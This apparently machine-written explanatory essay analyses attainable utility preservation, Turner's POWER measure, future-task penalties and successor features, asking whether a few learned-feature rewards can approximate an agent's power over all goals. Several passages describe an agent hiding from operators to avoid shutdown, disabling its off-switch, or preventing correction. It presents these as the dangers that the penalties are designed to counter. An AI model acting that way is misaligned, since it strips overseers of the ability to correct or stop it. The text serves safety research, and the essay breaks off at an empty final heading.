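# Rewards over a few learned features as a substitute for power over all goals

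## Background: power, the AUP penalty and rewards built from features

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for training an AI agent to carry out a task without doing needless damage. The agent earns reward for the task and loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other, auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced AUP in *Conservative Agency* (2019), using randomly drawn auxiliary goals in gridworlds, toy environments where an agent moves around a board of a few squares.

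Alexander Turner, the first author, later developed a formal measure of power with other colleagues. It averages how well an agent could do from a given position over a distribution of goals. An agent whose power barely changes has neither closed off many options nor gained many new ones. AUP is meant to produce a similar result using a list of goals short enough to compute with. In large environments, the list has shrunk to a few goals, or even one, built from features learned by a neural network.

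### A map with a dead end and a hub

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state s, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

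For example, an agent could be in a building with five states. At the start, it can wait, step into a dead end, or step into a hub. The dead end has no exit. From the hub, the agent must enter either Room A or Room B, and the door locks permanently behind it.

An agent that never stops acting could accumulate unlimited reward, so the model discounts later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The optimal value of a state s under a reward function R, written V(s, R), is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from s. Turner also calls this attainable utility, which is where attainable utility preservation (AUP) gets its name.

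All of this treats a reward function as a goal. Turner, who co-wrote *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, has since called that a misconception about how training works. Blogging as turntrout, he argues that reward signals mostly set how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. His objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, because optimal value measures how much reward an agent could collect, regardless of what its training has disposed it to do.

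### Visit distributions

Where a policy takes the agent is a fact about the building, and the rewards have no part in it. One can therefore describe a policy by the discounted time it spends in each state from a given starting point. This list of times is the policy's visit distribution. From the start of the map, with γ = 0.9, four are possible:

| Policy | Start | Dead end | Hub | Room A | Room B |
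|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the dead end | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub, then Room A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Hub, then Room B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

Every row sums to 10, because every policy has the same total discounted time to spend.

To find what a policy is worth, multiply the time in each state by the reward there and add up the results. Mathematicians call this the dot product of the two lists. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in the dead end, 0.2 in Room A, 0.8 in Room B and 0 elsewhere. The four rows then come to 0, 4.5, 1.62 and 6.48. The optimal value of the start is the largest of them, 6.48, and the best plan is to go through the hub to Room B. In general,

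V(s, R) = max over f in F(s) of f · R

where F(s) is the set of visit distributions that the agent can produce from s. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, build their theory on this form, which keeps the environment, F(s), apart from the goal, R. If the dead end's reward goes up to 0.9, the second row comes to 8.1 and the agent does best to walk into the dead end and stay there. So a state with no options can still be the right place to go for some particular goal, and any claim that the hub is the more powerful position has to be a claim about many goals taken together.

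### Average optimal value and POWER

One prominent view in philosophy holds that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a formula by treating the goal as uncertain. They draw the reward function R from a probability distribution over reward functions, the reward distribution, and take the mean of the optimal value:

average optimal value of s = E[V(s, R)]

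Here E is the average over draws of R. In the simplest distribution, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. These rewards are called IID (independent and identically distributed).

From the dead end the agent has one future. It collects that state's reward at every step, which makes R(dead end)/(1 − γ) in total, and since a uniform draw averages 1/2, the average optimal value is 5 at γ = 0.9. From the hub the agent collects the hub's own reward once and then the reward of the better room at every later step:

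V(hub, R) = R(hub) + (γ/(1 − γ)) · max(R(A), R(B))

The larger of two uniform draws has density 2x, because both draws fall below x with probability x², and so it averages 2/3. The hub's average optimal value is therefore 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5.

As a measure of power this has two defects. It counts the reward of the present state, over which the agent has no control, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the same two positions score 50 and 66.5, though nothing about the building has changed. Turner and colleagues subtract the present reward and rescale:

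POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, R) − R(s)]

For the dead end, V − R is γ/(1 − γ) times the reward there. The factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER cancels the γ terms, so the dead end's POWER is the average of one reward draw, 1/2. The hub's POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. Neither value depends on the discount rate.

The difference comes entirely from the maximum. A policy fixed before the rewards were drawn would earn the same on average wherever it led, because every state's reward has the same mean and every policy has the same total time to divide among the states. Options add value only because the agent chooses among them after the goal is known. If the hub led to k rooms instead of two, its POWER would be k/(k + 1), so the first few rooms would add a lot and the hundredth would add almost nothing.

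POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in a state it reaches. Turner and colleagues show this by comparing two states in a slightly different diagram. In the first, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, and POWER is again 2/3. In the second, the agent can stay put, but it can visit the neighbouring state only every other step. The second state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls to 7/12 as γ nears 1. All these figures are for uniform IID rewards, and a different reward distribution can change how the states rank by POWER.

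POWER is narrower than the everyday word suggests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the definition and its two corrections, and argues against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from it. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, but Thorstad points out that those goals might be to benefit humanity or to drink green tea. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from a high score. The narrow sense is closer to what a designer needs for a penalty on side effects, because breaking things tends to reduce an agent's ability to achieve goals.

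### The AUP penalty

A designer can usually write down what an agent should do, but it is much harder to write down everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the burden of specifying both as the reason to generate the penalty automatically. For example, a housekeeping robot should clean the dining room without rearranging the furniture, but it should also not scratch the table, let the cat out or flood the sink, and nobody can list every such effect. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, see this as a version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about the many effects that any one action has.

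AUP replaces the list with a test of the agent's ability to pursue goals. In *Conservative Agency*, the designers get several tries at supplying a reward function, and they correct it after watching the agent make mistakes. Correcting a factory robot's reward does not help if the robot has already smashed the equipment it would need for the corrected task. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the right goal even before anyone has told it what that goal is. Turner (2022) hopes, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the correct one.

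The penalty needs one more quantity. Write Q(s, a, R) for the most discounted reward the agent can collect if it takes action a in state s and afterwards acts optimally for R. Write ∅ for the action of doing nothing. With n auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ,

Penalty(s, a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Q(s, a, Rᵢ) − Q(s, ∅, Rᵢ)|

The agent then trains on its task reward minus λ times this penalty, where the designer chooses λ to set how cautious the agent should be. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli use this form. The 2019 version used the sum instead of the mean and divided it by the total value available after doing nothing, so that the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards would cancel.

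Suppose that waiting is the do-nothing action on the map, γ = 0.9, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 in Room B and 0 elsewhere. Waiting one step keeps Room B within reach and is worth 7.29. Moving to the hub is worth 8.1, since the agent reaches Room B a step sooner, and entering the dead end is worth 0. The penalty is therefore 0.81 for the hub and 7.29 for the dead end, which is the desired ranking. If the reward is 1 in the dead end and 0 elsewhere, the penalties are 8.1 for the hub and 0.9 for the dead end, which reverses the ranking. With three auxiliary rewards, one each for the dead end, Room A and Room B, the mean penalties are 3.24 for the hub and 5.16 for the dead end, so the ranking is again the desired one. At least on a map this small, the penalty can rank actions wrongly when the only auxiliary reward is badly placed.

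In the first of those cases, the agent was penalized 0.81 at the hub for becoming slightly better at reaching Room B. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli penalize gains as well as losses because an agent about to be shut down could hide from its operators, which would raise its ability to pursue nearly every goal compared with doing nothing. If only losses were penalized, it could hide without penalty. Because AUP penalizes gains, a blog post by turntrout describes it as giving the agent an ordinary task and adding "but don't gain power".

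The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent isn't penalized for standing still or for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the moving hands of a clock. But this comparison can penalize the agent for preventing damage that its own earlier action would cause. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, raised an example from the paper by Krakovna and colleagues in an interview with Turner, who had no clean fix for it. An agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will wreck the house unless the agent shuts the door again. Once the door is open, doing nothing means a wrecked house, so shutting the door counts as a change and draws a penalty.

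Filan also asked why the penalty is based on the robot's abilities when a broken vase is a loss to its owner. Turner answered that the robot's actions are known, while a human's actions are very hard to write down. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is some limit to how much people can lose. Turner acknowledged that the robot's abilities do not always reflect what people value.

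Turner informally explained why random goals are relevant to the right one by saying that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise or fall together. A dead agent can pursue neither of two goals, and a faster one can probably pursue both better. Turner had no formal account of this in 2019, and the work on POWER began as an attempt to find one.

### From a number for every state to a few features

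In the 2019 gridworlds, each auxiliary reward function was a table that gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent had 30 of these tables by default, and it learned how well it could do under each over 6,000 short episodes. This was practical because the boards had only dozens of states.

SafeLife, the test environment of the 2020 paper, has billions of possible states. It is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Just 35 cells, each alive or dead, allow about 34 billion arrangements. A table with one entry for each state would be unwieldy, and learning the entries would be even harder. When the rewards of different states are independent, the agent can't use its experience of one arrangement to estimate the reward of another, even if the two differ in a single cell. It would have to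 visit an enormous share of the states before it could estimate the Q-values in the penalty, but it would visit most of them once or never.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli therefore used part of an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together, to shorten the description of a state. The encoder compresses an observation into a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the observation from that list. Training adjusts both networks to bring the reconstruction close to the original, so the list comes to hold the information most useful for reconstructing it. In SafeLife, the agent first gathered 100,000 observations by wandering at random. The researchers then trained a variational autoencoder on them (a type whose encoder produces a probability distribution over short lists instead of one fixed list) and kept only the encoder.

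The numbers that the encoder computes from a state s are its features, φ₁(s) to φₖ(s). A feature-linear reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Choosing k weights fixes the reward of every state, including states the agent has never seen, and states with similar features get similar rewards. A network can therefore learn to predict the reward and plan for it. In SafeLife, the researchers drew each weight at random between 0 and 1 and tried encoders with 1, 4, 16 and 64 features. By default, they used one feature and one auxiliary reward, equal to the encoder's output. Agents trained with this setup did noticeably less damage than agents trained without a penalty.

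Writing a reward as a weighted sum of features need not rule out any reward function. As *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, the sum can recover a reward function exactly if that function is one of the features. But designers use AUP because they don't know the true reward function, so they cannot make sure that the features include it. The encoder learned its features by reconstructing images from a random walk, and these features may or may not capture what people would mind losing. In the five-state building, if the encoder gave Room A and Room B the same features, every feature-linear reward would be equal in the two rooms, and the penalty would not reflect the choice between them, which raises the hub's power from 1/2 to 2/3.

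At this scale, a designer computes the AUP penalty from a few rewards, perhaps only one, that are linear in the features. The designer hopes this penalty reflects the agent's power over all goals, including the one that nobody managed to specify.

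## What the few rewards are supposed to match

A penalty computed from a few rewards could be a substitute for any of three quantities. The first is the change in average power, which is how much an action raises or lowers POWER compared with doing nothing. The second is the full penalty, which is the AUP penalty averaged over every reward function in the reward distribution. The third is the loss to the true goal, which is the goal the designers would have written down if they could.

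The AUP papers aim to preserve value for the true goal. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues write that they can accept an agent that wastes time pacing a factory floor, but not one that destroys this value. Nobody can compute that loss directly, so average power and the full penalty are both used to estimate it, and their estimates can disagree.

### Converting Q-values into POWER

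Suppose that reward depends only on the state. An agent that takes action a in state s collects R(s) and moves to a next state, s_a. Doing nothing also collects R(s), and leads to s_∅. The present reward cancels:

Q(s, a, R) − Q(s, ∅, R) = γ · [V(s_a, R) − V(s_∅, R)]

If the next state is random, V here means the average over the possible next states. The definition of POWER from Turner and colleagues can be rearranged to give the average optimal value of any state x:

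E[V(x, R)] = E[R(x)] + (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER(x)

Now average the first equation over reward functions and substitute the second. If every state has the same mean reward, the E[R] terms cancel, which leaves

E[Q(s, a, R) − Q(s, ∅, R)] = (γ²/(1 − γ)) · [POWER(s_a) − POWER(s_∅)]

The same conversion works for any pair of actions. In the five-state building, the hub's POWER is 2/3 and the dead end's is 1/2. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 8.1, so entering the hub should be worth 8.1 × 1/6 = 1.35 more on average than entering the dead end. The two states' average optimal values were 6.5 and 5, and discounting the difference by one step also gives 1.35.

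Unlike IID rewards, feature-linear rewards usually have different means in different states. In SafeLife the weights average 1/2, so a state with larger features has a higher mean reward. The right-hand side then needs an extra term, γ times the difference in mean reward between the two next states. For rewards between 0 and 1, that term is at most γ, while the factor multiplying POWER is about 98 at γ = 0.99. The extra term therefore matters mainly when the difference in POWER is tiny or the agent discounts heavily.

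### When the penalty and the change in power part

The full penalty averages the size of the change in each goal's optimal value, ignoring direction. In his thesis, Turner proves that this average is at least as large as the change in average optimal value. Let G be the mean gain across all goals, counting losses as zero, and let L be the mean loss, counting gains as zero. The full penalty is G + L, which is at least as large as the change in the average, G − L, because L is never negative.

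Suppose doing nothing leaves the agent in a hall with doors to Rooms A and B, and another action takes it to a different hall with doors to Rooms C and D. As before, each door locks behind the agent. Rewards are uniform and IID, and γ is close to 1, so the per-step value of a hall is the reward of its best room. Each hall has a POWER of 2/3, so moving to the other hall doesn't change average power.

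For any particular goal, though, the best of A and B will differ from the best of C and D. The larger of the two is the largest of four draws, so it averages 4/5. Their sum averages 4/3, so the smaller one averages 4/3 − 4/5 = 8/15, and the mean gap is 4/5 − 8/15 = 4/15. At γ = 0.99, before rescaling to a per-step figure, this gap produces a penalty of about 26 for an action that has no effect on average power.

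The same method gives the figures for other actions open to an agent that would otherwise keep A and B:

| Action | Rooms available afterwards | Mean gain G | Mean loss L | Change in power, G − L | Full penalty, G + L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock Room B | A | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| Open two more rooms | A, B, C, D | 2/15 | 0 | +2/15 | 2/15 |
| Swap halls | C, D | 2/15 | 2/15 | 0 | 4/15 |
| Enter an unrelated dead end | E | 1/12 | 1/4 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

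Swapping halls draws a larger penalty than locking Room B, though only locking Room B reduces power. Locking Room B and entering the dead end reduce power by the same amount, yet one draws twice the penalty of the other. So even an agent that averaged over every possible goal, with no sampling error, would not rank these actions by how much they reduce power. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a blog post on the early experiments, describes the penalty as depending mainly on changes in power and secondarily on whether an action slightly raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve many goals. Swapping halls doesn't change power, so its entire penalty comes from the second factor.

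The two measures agree in size when every goal gains or every goal loses, because then either L or G is zero. This happens when an action only removes options or only adds them. Turner also proves that the measures rank certain actions the same way in the limit where γ approaches 1. If two actions both remove long-run options that doing nothing would keep, and one removes everything the other does and more, that action has both the larger full penalty and the larger loss of power. Shutdown is the extreme case, since an agent that is off can collect no reward for almost any goal.

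Turner and colleagues suspect that real damage usually changes the abilities to pursue different goals in the same direction. If they are right, the full penalty and the change in power will mostly agree, and the ability to pursue the true goal will usually rise or fall with the others. Whether they are right depends on the environment, and they would be wrong in a small environment like the swap.

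When the measures disagree, the full penalty is the safer guide to the true goal. Power can stay the same while half of all goals lose value, as in the swap, but the full penalty is never smaller than the mean loss. If the penalty is 0.01 per step, at most one goal in ten can lose 0.1 per step or more. This protects the true goal only to the extent that it resembles a typical draw from the reward distribution, and uniform random rewards don't much resemble what a factory owner wants.

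### Why gains count against the agent

There is a formal argument for using the signed change instead. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an assistant that does not yet know its true reward function. The human will correct it by revealing that function at some random later step, and until then the assistant must act on its prior beliefs. They prove that the assistant's expected return splits into the average reward it collects before the correction and its discounted POWER at the correction. If every state has the same mean reward, the first part is the same whatever the assistant does, so the best policy is to be as powerful as possible when the correction comes.

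If the probability p of correction is the same at each step, the solution can be rewritten to resemble AUP. The assistant maximizes its expected reward minus p/(1 − p) times the drop in average optimal value relative to doing nothing. This multiplier corresponds to λ and is larger when the correction is likely to come soon. But a gain in power counts as a negative drop, so the assistant earns a bonus for it.

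This doesn't settle the matter against absolute values, because the model leaves out the reason for using them. In the model, the timing of the correction doesn't depend on what the assistant does, so the assistant can't avoid it. Turner and colleagues warn that outside the model, an agent maximizing its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it, or might move so far away that they can't easily reach it.

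According to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalizing the agent's losses of power addresses the danger that it becomes less able to do the right thing, and penalizing its gains addresses the danger that people become less able to get it to do so. The protection is partial, since an agent could still manipulate people without gaining power.

Absolute values alone are also not enough. Turner and colleagues give an example in *Conservative Agency* in which the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing now is worth γ/(1 − γ), because Q-values assume optimal behaviour from the next step on, which here means disabling the switch. The difference is only 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250 at their discount rate of 0.996.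 They fix this by using a model of the environment to compare acting and then waiting several steps with waiting the whole time.

A designer can also give a particular concern its own reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines a reward that is 1 while the off-switch works and 0 otherwise. The proposal ranks several objectives in strict order, with access to the switch above an AUP-type penalty and the ordinary task last. An agent that disables the switch loses that reward, regardless of how doing so affects its power.

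### Averaging over possible later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues instead start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their agent earns a bonus for its ability to complete a later task. Each possible later task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely. A task is worth γ^N if its goal is N steps away and nothing if the agent can't reach it.

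An agent waiting at the start of the five-state building can reach all five states, and at γ = 0.9 its average over later tasks is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81)/5 = 0.884. The hub scores 0.56 and the dead end 0.2. This average ranks the hub above the dead end, as POWER does, and uses one goal per state. Turner and colleagues point out that the method is approximately a special case of their theorem, with rewards of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere.

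Such simple tasks leave out a lot, but Krakovna and colleagues expect them to cover more complicated ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can still do a job that needs both.

Like POWER, the plain version rewards gains, which causes a problem called interference. If a human is about to eat some food, every later task involving that food will soon be impossible, so the agent can raise its bonus by taking the food away. The corrected version adds a second, imaginary agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. A later task now gives a reward only once both agents have reached its goal. In a deterministic environment, the value of the task becomes the smaller of the two agents' values, so the real agent gets no credit for doing better than the idle one. The hub's score drops to 0.504, because standing a step closer to the rooms no longer helps.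 In deterministic environments, an agent with no current task then provably has no incentive to depart from the default course of events.

The plain future-task bonus rewards a gain, the filtered bonus ignores it, and AUP penalizes it. They would score the swap as 0, −2/15 and −4/15, respectively, under the uniform rewards of the hall example. A few rewards might match one of these measures quite well and another badly, so anyone who claims that those rewards "capture power" has to specify which measure is meant.

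### Measuring the power of people instead

All of these methods measure what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes both AUP and future tasks for this, describing them as protecting the agent's own options. Damage near a robot will often affect the robot's abilities, but *Attainable Utility Preservation* concedes that effects on the other side of the world may not.

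One alternative is to average over other agents' values. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the acting agent a probability distribution over the value functions of whoever will use the environment next. When the agent finishes, it receives a bonus based on how well those others can expect to do. The bonus can be their average value, the value in the worst case, or an average that gives no extra credit for leaving anyone better off than at the start. An agent that walks off with the only hammer keeps all its own options but would lose part of this bonus.

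A more ambitious alternative is to measure people's power over a wide range of goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposed such a measure, partly because people's actual goals change and are hard to infer. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the idea from a list of axioms. A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's capability for that goal is the discounted probability of reaching it, given how people really behave and what the AI system does. Individual power is

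I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where C is the capability for each goal, the sum runs over all the person's possible goals, and the authors suggest ζ = 2. Leaving discounting aside, someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who has an even chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. A plain average over the same list of goals would rate these two people equally. Heitzig and Potham want reliable options to count for more, and they also give extra weight to people with little power when they add up a population.

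Their AI system tries to increase this quantity, so unlike AUP, it has no reason to avoid gains. It also needs a model of how people act for each goal they might have, whereas AUP needs only the agent's own values. Not needing such a model is a large part of AUP's appeal. But because AUP uses only the agent's values, a few auxiliary rewards can track human power only where the agent's abilities and people's abilities rise and fall together.

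### How close the match has to be

The strictest standard is that the penalty computed from the few rewards equals the full penalty. A constant factor between the two would not matter, because the designer could divide λ by it and the agent would behave identically.

A weaker standard is that the few rewards rank actions by penalty in the same order as the full set. The agent can still act differently, because it weighs the penalty against its task reward. Suppose a detour earns 5 and a shortcut through fragile equipment earns 8. If the full penalties are 1 and 6 and the penalty weight λ is 1, the detour wins by 4 to 2. If the few rewards give penalties of 1 and 3, the order is the same but the shortcut wins by 5 to 4. Doubling λ would restore the detour, but the same λ applies in every state, and a value high enough for this choice might stop the agent from doing useful work elsewhere.

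The weakest standard requires the few rewards to produce large penalties for large changes and little or no penalty for small ones. It best fits the aim of the AUP papers, which is to rule out destruction while tolerating wasted steps. The designer can meet the second requirement with almost no effort. Turner proves that if an action and doing nothing lead to states that can each reach the other in one step, then the penalty is below 1 for any auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. The largest possible penalties approach 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. So with exact Q-values, even badly chosen rewards will not produce a large penalty for a step that the agent can immediately undo.

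There is no such guarantee for missed alarms. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 in Room A and 0 everywhere else, the agent gets no penalty for locking Room B forever. The difficult part of matching is therefore ensuring that every large loss lowers, or at least changes, the value of one of the few rewards.

### Four sources of mismatch

Four steps lead from the change in POWER to the number an agent computes, and each step can introduce an error.

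1. The designer replaces the average change with the average absolute change. The swap shows how far apart these can be even with every goal included.
2. The designer replaces the distribution over all reward functions with one over feature-linear rewards, which are always equal in states with the same features.
3. The designer replaces the average over that distribution with the average of a few draws, which may be unrepresentative.
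4. The agent replaces the optimal Q-values with estimates from a neural network.

Drawing more auxiliary rewards helps only with the third of these errors. It may even make an error in the learned values look like a real effect, because taking absolute values turns noise into a penalty. Suppose an action changes nothing, and the network's estimates for acting and for doing nothing have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty should be 0, but its average is 2/√π, or about 1.13. Averaging over a thousand auxiliary rewards with such errors would bring the penalty closer to 1.13. Doing nothing always has a penalty of exactly 0, because the agent compares an estimate with itself, so noisy estimates push the agent toward inaction. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained the auxiliary network for a million steps and then froze it while the agent learned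 its task, so later training could not correct such errors.

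## What successor features span and what they leave out

A designer whose encoder computes d features would need only d auxiliary rewards, one equal to each feature, if two conditions held. The goals worth protecting would have to be weighted sums of the features, and the value of a weighted sum of rewards would have to equal the same weighted sum of their separate values. An action that left all d Q-values unchanged would then leave the agent just as able to pursue every one of those goals.

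Researchers have studied both premises in work on transfer, where an agent that has learned some tasks tries to do well at new ones in the same environment. Their main tool is the successor feature.

### Values add up along a fixed policy

Take a feature-linear reward R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s) and fix a policy π. If the agent starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, the policy's value is

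V^π(s₀, R) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Now write out each reward as its weighted sum and collect the terms that share a weight:

V^π(s₀, R) = w₁ψ₁ + … + w_dψ_d, where ψᵢ = E[φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + …]

The numbers ψ₁ to ψ_d are the successor features of π at s₀. Each is the expected discounted total of one feature when the agent follows π from s₀. They don't depend on the weights, so when the goal changes, a single dot product with the new weights gives the policy's new value. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* derives the same result for Q-values, where the agent takes a given action and then follows π. Successor features obey the same recursion as ordinary values, with a feature in place of the reward, so any method that can learn values can learn them.

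If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the successor features are the policy's visit distribution. With fewer features, they are a summary of that distribution.

The building illustrates this if we add a Room C off the hub and use warmth and light as the two features. Room A is warm but dark, with features (1, 0). Room B is bright but cold, with features (0, 1). Room C is fairly warm and fairly bright, with features (0.8, 0.8). Both features are 0 everywhere else. At γ = 0.9, an agent that goes from the start through the hub spends 8.1 units of discounted time in whichever room it picks. The successor features of the three plans are therefore (8.1, 0), (0, 8.1) and (6.48, 6.48). For a goal that puts a weight of 0.5 on each feature, the plans are worth 4.05, 4.05 and 6.48.

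*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) shows that the basis rewards can be any d feature-linear rewards, not just the features themselves, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we know that the Room C plan is worth 12.96 when the reward is warmth plus light, and 6.48 when it is warmth alone. Subtracting gives 6.48 for light alone, and we can then work out the plan's value for any other mixture. The exact spanning result is that a fixed policy's values under d basis rewards determine its value under every weighted sum of them.

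### The best policy changes with the goal

The Q-values in the AUP penalty do not all belong to one policy. Each assumes that the agent acts optimally for its own auxiliary reward, so the policy can differ from one Q-value to the next. Dividing all the values in the building by 8.1 gives this comparison:

| Plan | Warmth only | Light only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Room A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
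| Go to Room B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go to Room C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best available | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Each plan's value in the last column is the average of its values in the other two. This doesn't hold for the optimal values, because the optimal values in the other two columns average 1, but no plan earns more than 0.8 in the last. Averaging the two optimal values assumes that the agent can be in Room A and Room B at the same time.

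The optimal value is V(s, w) = max over π of ψ^π(s) · w. Each policy's value is linear in the weights, so the optimal value is piecewise linear, with its slope changing where a different policy becomes best. It is also convex, meaning that the optimal value of an average of two goals is never above the average of their optimal values. This is because the best policy for the averaged goal can't beat the optimum on either original goal, so the average of its two values can't beat the average of the optima. The optimal values for the basis rewards therefore give an upper bound on the value of a mixed goal, but the true value can lie anywhere between that bound and the best value the known policies already achieve.

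Because of that gap, the penalty can fail to reflect a loss of access. Suppose a switch at the start permanently locks Room C. The agent can still reach Room A and Room B, so the optimal values for warmth and light both stay at 1, and a penalty computed from those two rewards is zero.

Now let the designer care about all weightings, with both weights uniform between 0 and 1. Without Room C, the optimal value is the larger weight, which averages 2/3. With Room C, let t be the smaller weight divided by the larger one, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Room C earns 0.8(1 + t) times the larger weight, so it is the best room whenever t is above 1/4. Over that range the multiplier averages 1.3, and below it the agent does better in Room A or Room B, where the multiplier is 1. The overall average is

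2/3 × (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1.3) = 2/3 × 1.225 ≈ 0.82

The average loss from locking Room C is thus 0.15. Three quarters of all weightings lose something, and the goal with both weights equal to 1 loses 0.6 out of 1.6. Testing only the two basis rewards would detect none of this loss.

The two basis rewards can also give the larger penalty to the less harmful action. If the agent locks Room A instead, the optimal value for warmth falls from 1 to 0.8 and the value for light stays the same, so the mean penalty is 0.1. But Room A is the best choice under hardly any weighting while Room C is open, so the average loss over the whole square is only about 0.008. Locking Room C causes an average loss 18 times as large. The basis rewards therefore fail even the weaker standard of ranking the actions correctly.

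A reward with random weights, like those in SafeLife, would do better in this case. It has a three in four chance of detecting the loss of Room C, because its weights can define a goal for which the compromise is best.

### Getting more out of the policies already learned

An agent that stores successor features can evaluate its old policies for any new weighting. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* combines these evaluations with a rule called generalized policy improvement. Given stored policies π₁ to πₙ and a new reward, the agent works out the Q-value of every action under every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest figure:

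π(s) = the action a that maximizes maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a, R)

Because the agent repeats the comparison in every state, it can follow one stored policy for a while and then switch to another. If the Q-values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state, and it can be better than all of them.

Suppose the agent has stored only the plans for Room A and Room B, and the new goal is half warmth and half light. At the hub, the agent considers entering Room C and following the Room A plan from then on. The door would lock behind it, so it would stay there and collect 0.8 per step. That beats the 0.5 it would get in Room A or Room B, so it goes to Room C, although neither stored plan leads there. But if Room C lay at the end of a passage and both stored plans led back out of that passage, the agent would see no benefit in entering the passage and would settle for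 0.5.

The guarantee has three error terms. Let R be the new reward, R′ a feature-linear reward that stands in for it, and R₁ to Rₙ the rewards whose optimal policies the agent has stored. Let η be the largest error in the estimated Q-values. Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · (max|R − R′| + minⱼ max|R′ − Rⱼ| + η)

where each max runs over all states and actions. The terms measure how far the goal lies outside the span, how far the stand-in is from the nearest goal that the agent has already solved, and how badly the agent has estimated its values. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 200. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't produce a shortfall of more than 100, so a distance of 0.5 from the nearest solved goal is already enough to make the guarantee empty.

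In practice the method can do much better than this worst case. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes a test on a simulated two-joint robotic arm that had to reach 12 target positions. The agent trained on only four of them, but its performance on the others also improved. The researchers had supplied the distances to all 12 targets as features, so every test goal was in the span. With SafeLife's encoder, there is no guarantee that the test goals will be in the span.

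A designer could use stored policies to compute a penalty for thousands of weightings, using one dot product per policy and weighting. But the stored values can be too low even when the policies let an agent act well. At the start of the building, both stored plans are worth 0.5 for the mixed goal. An agent that follows generalized policy improvement would earn 0.8, because of a switch it makes at the hub that the stored values don't include. The highest stored value is therefore only a lower bound on the optimal value, and at the start it is 0.5 whether Room C is open or locked. To detect the difference, the designer would have to evaluate the improved policy or train a policy on a goal that favours Room C.

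### How many policies cover every weighting

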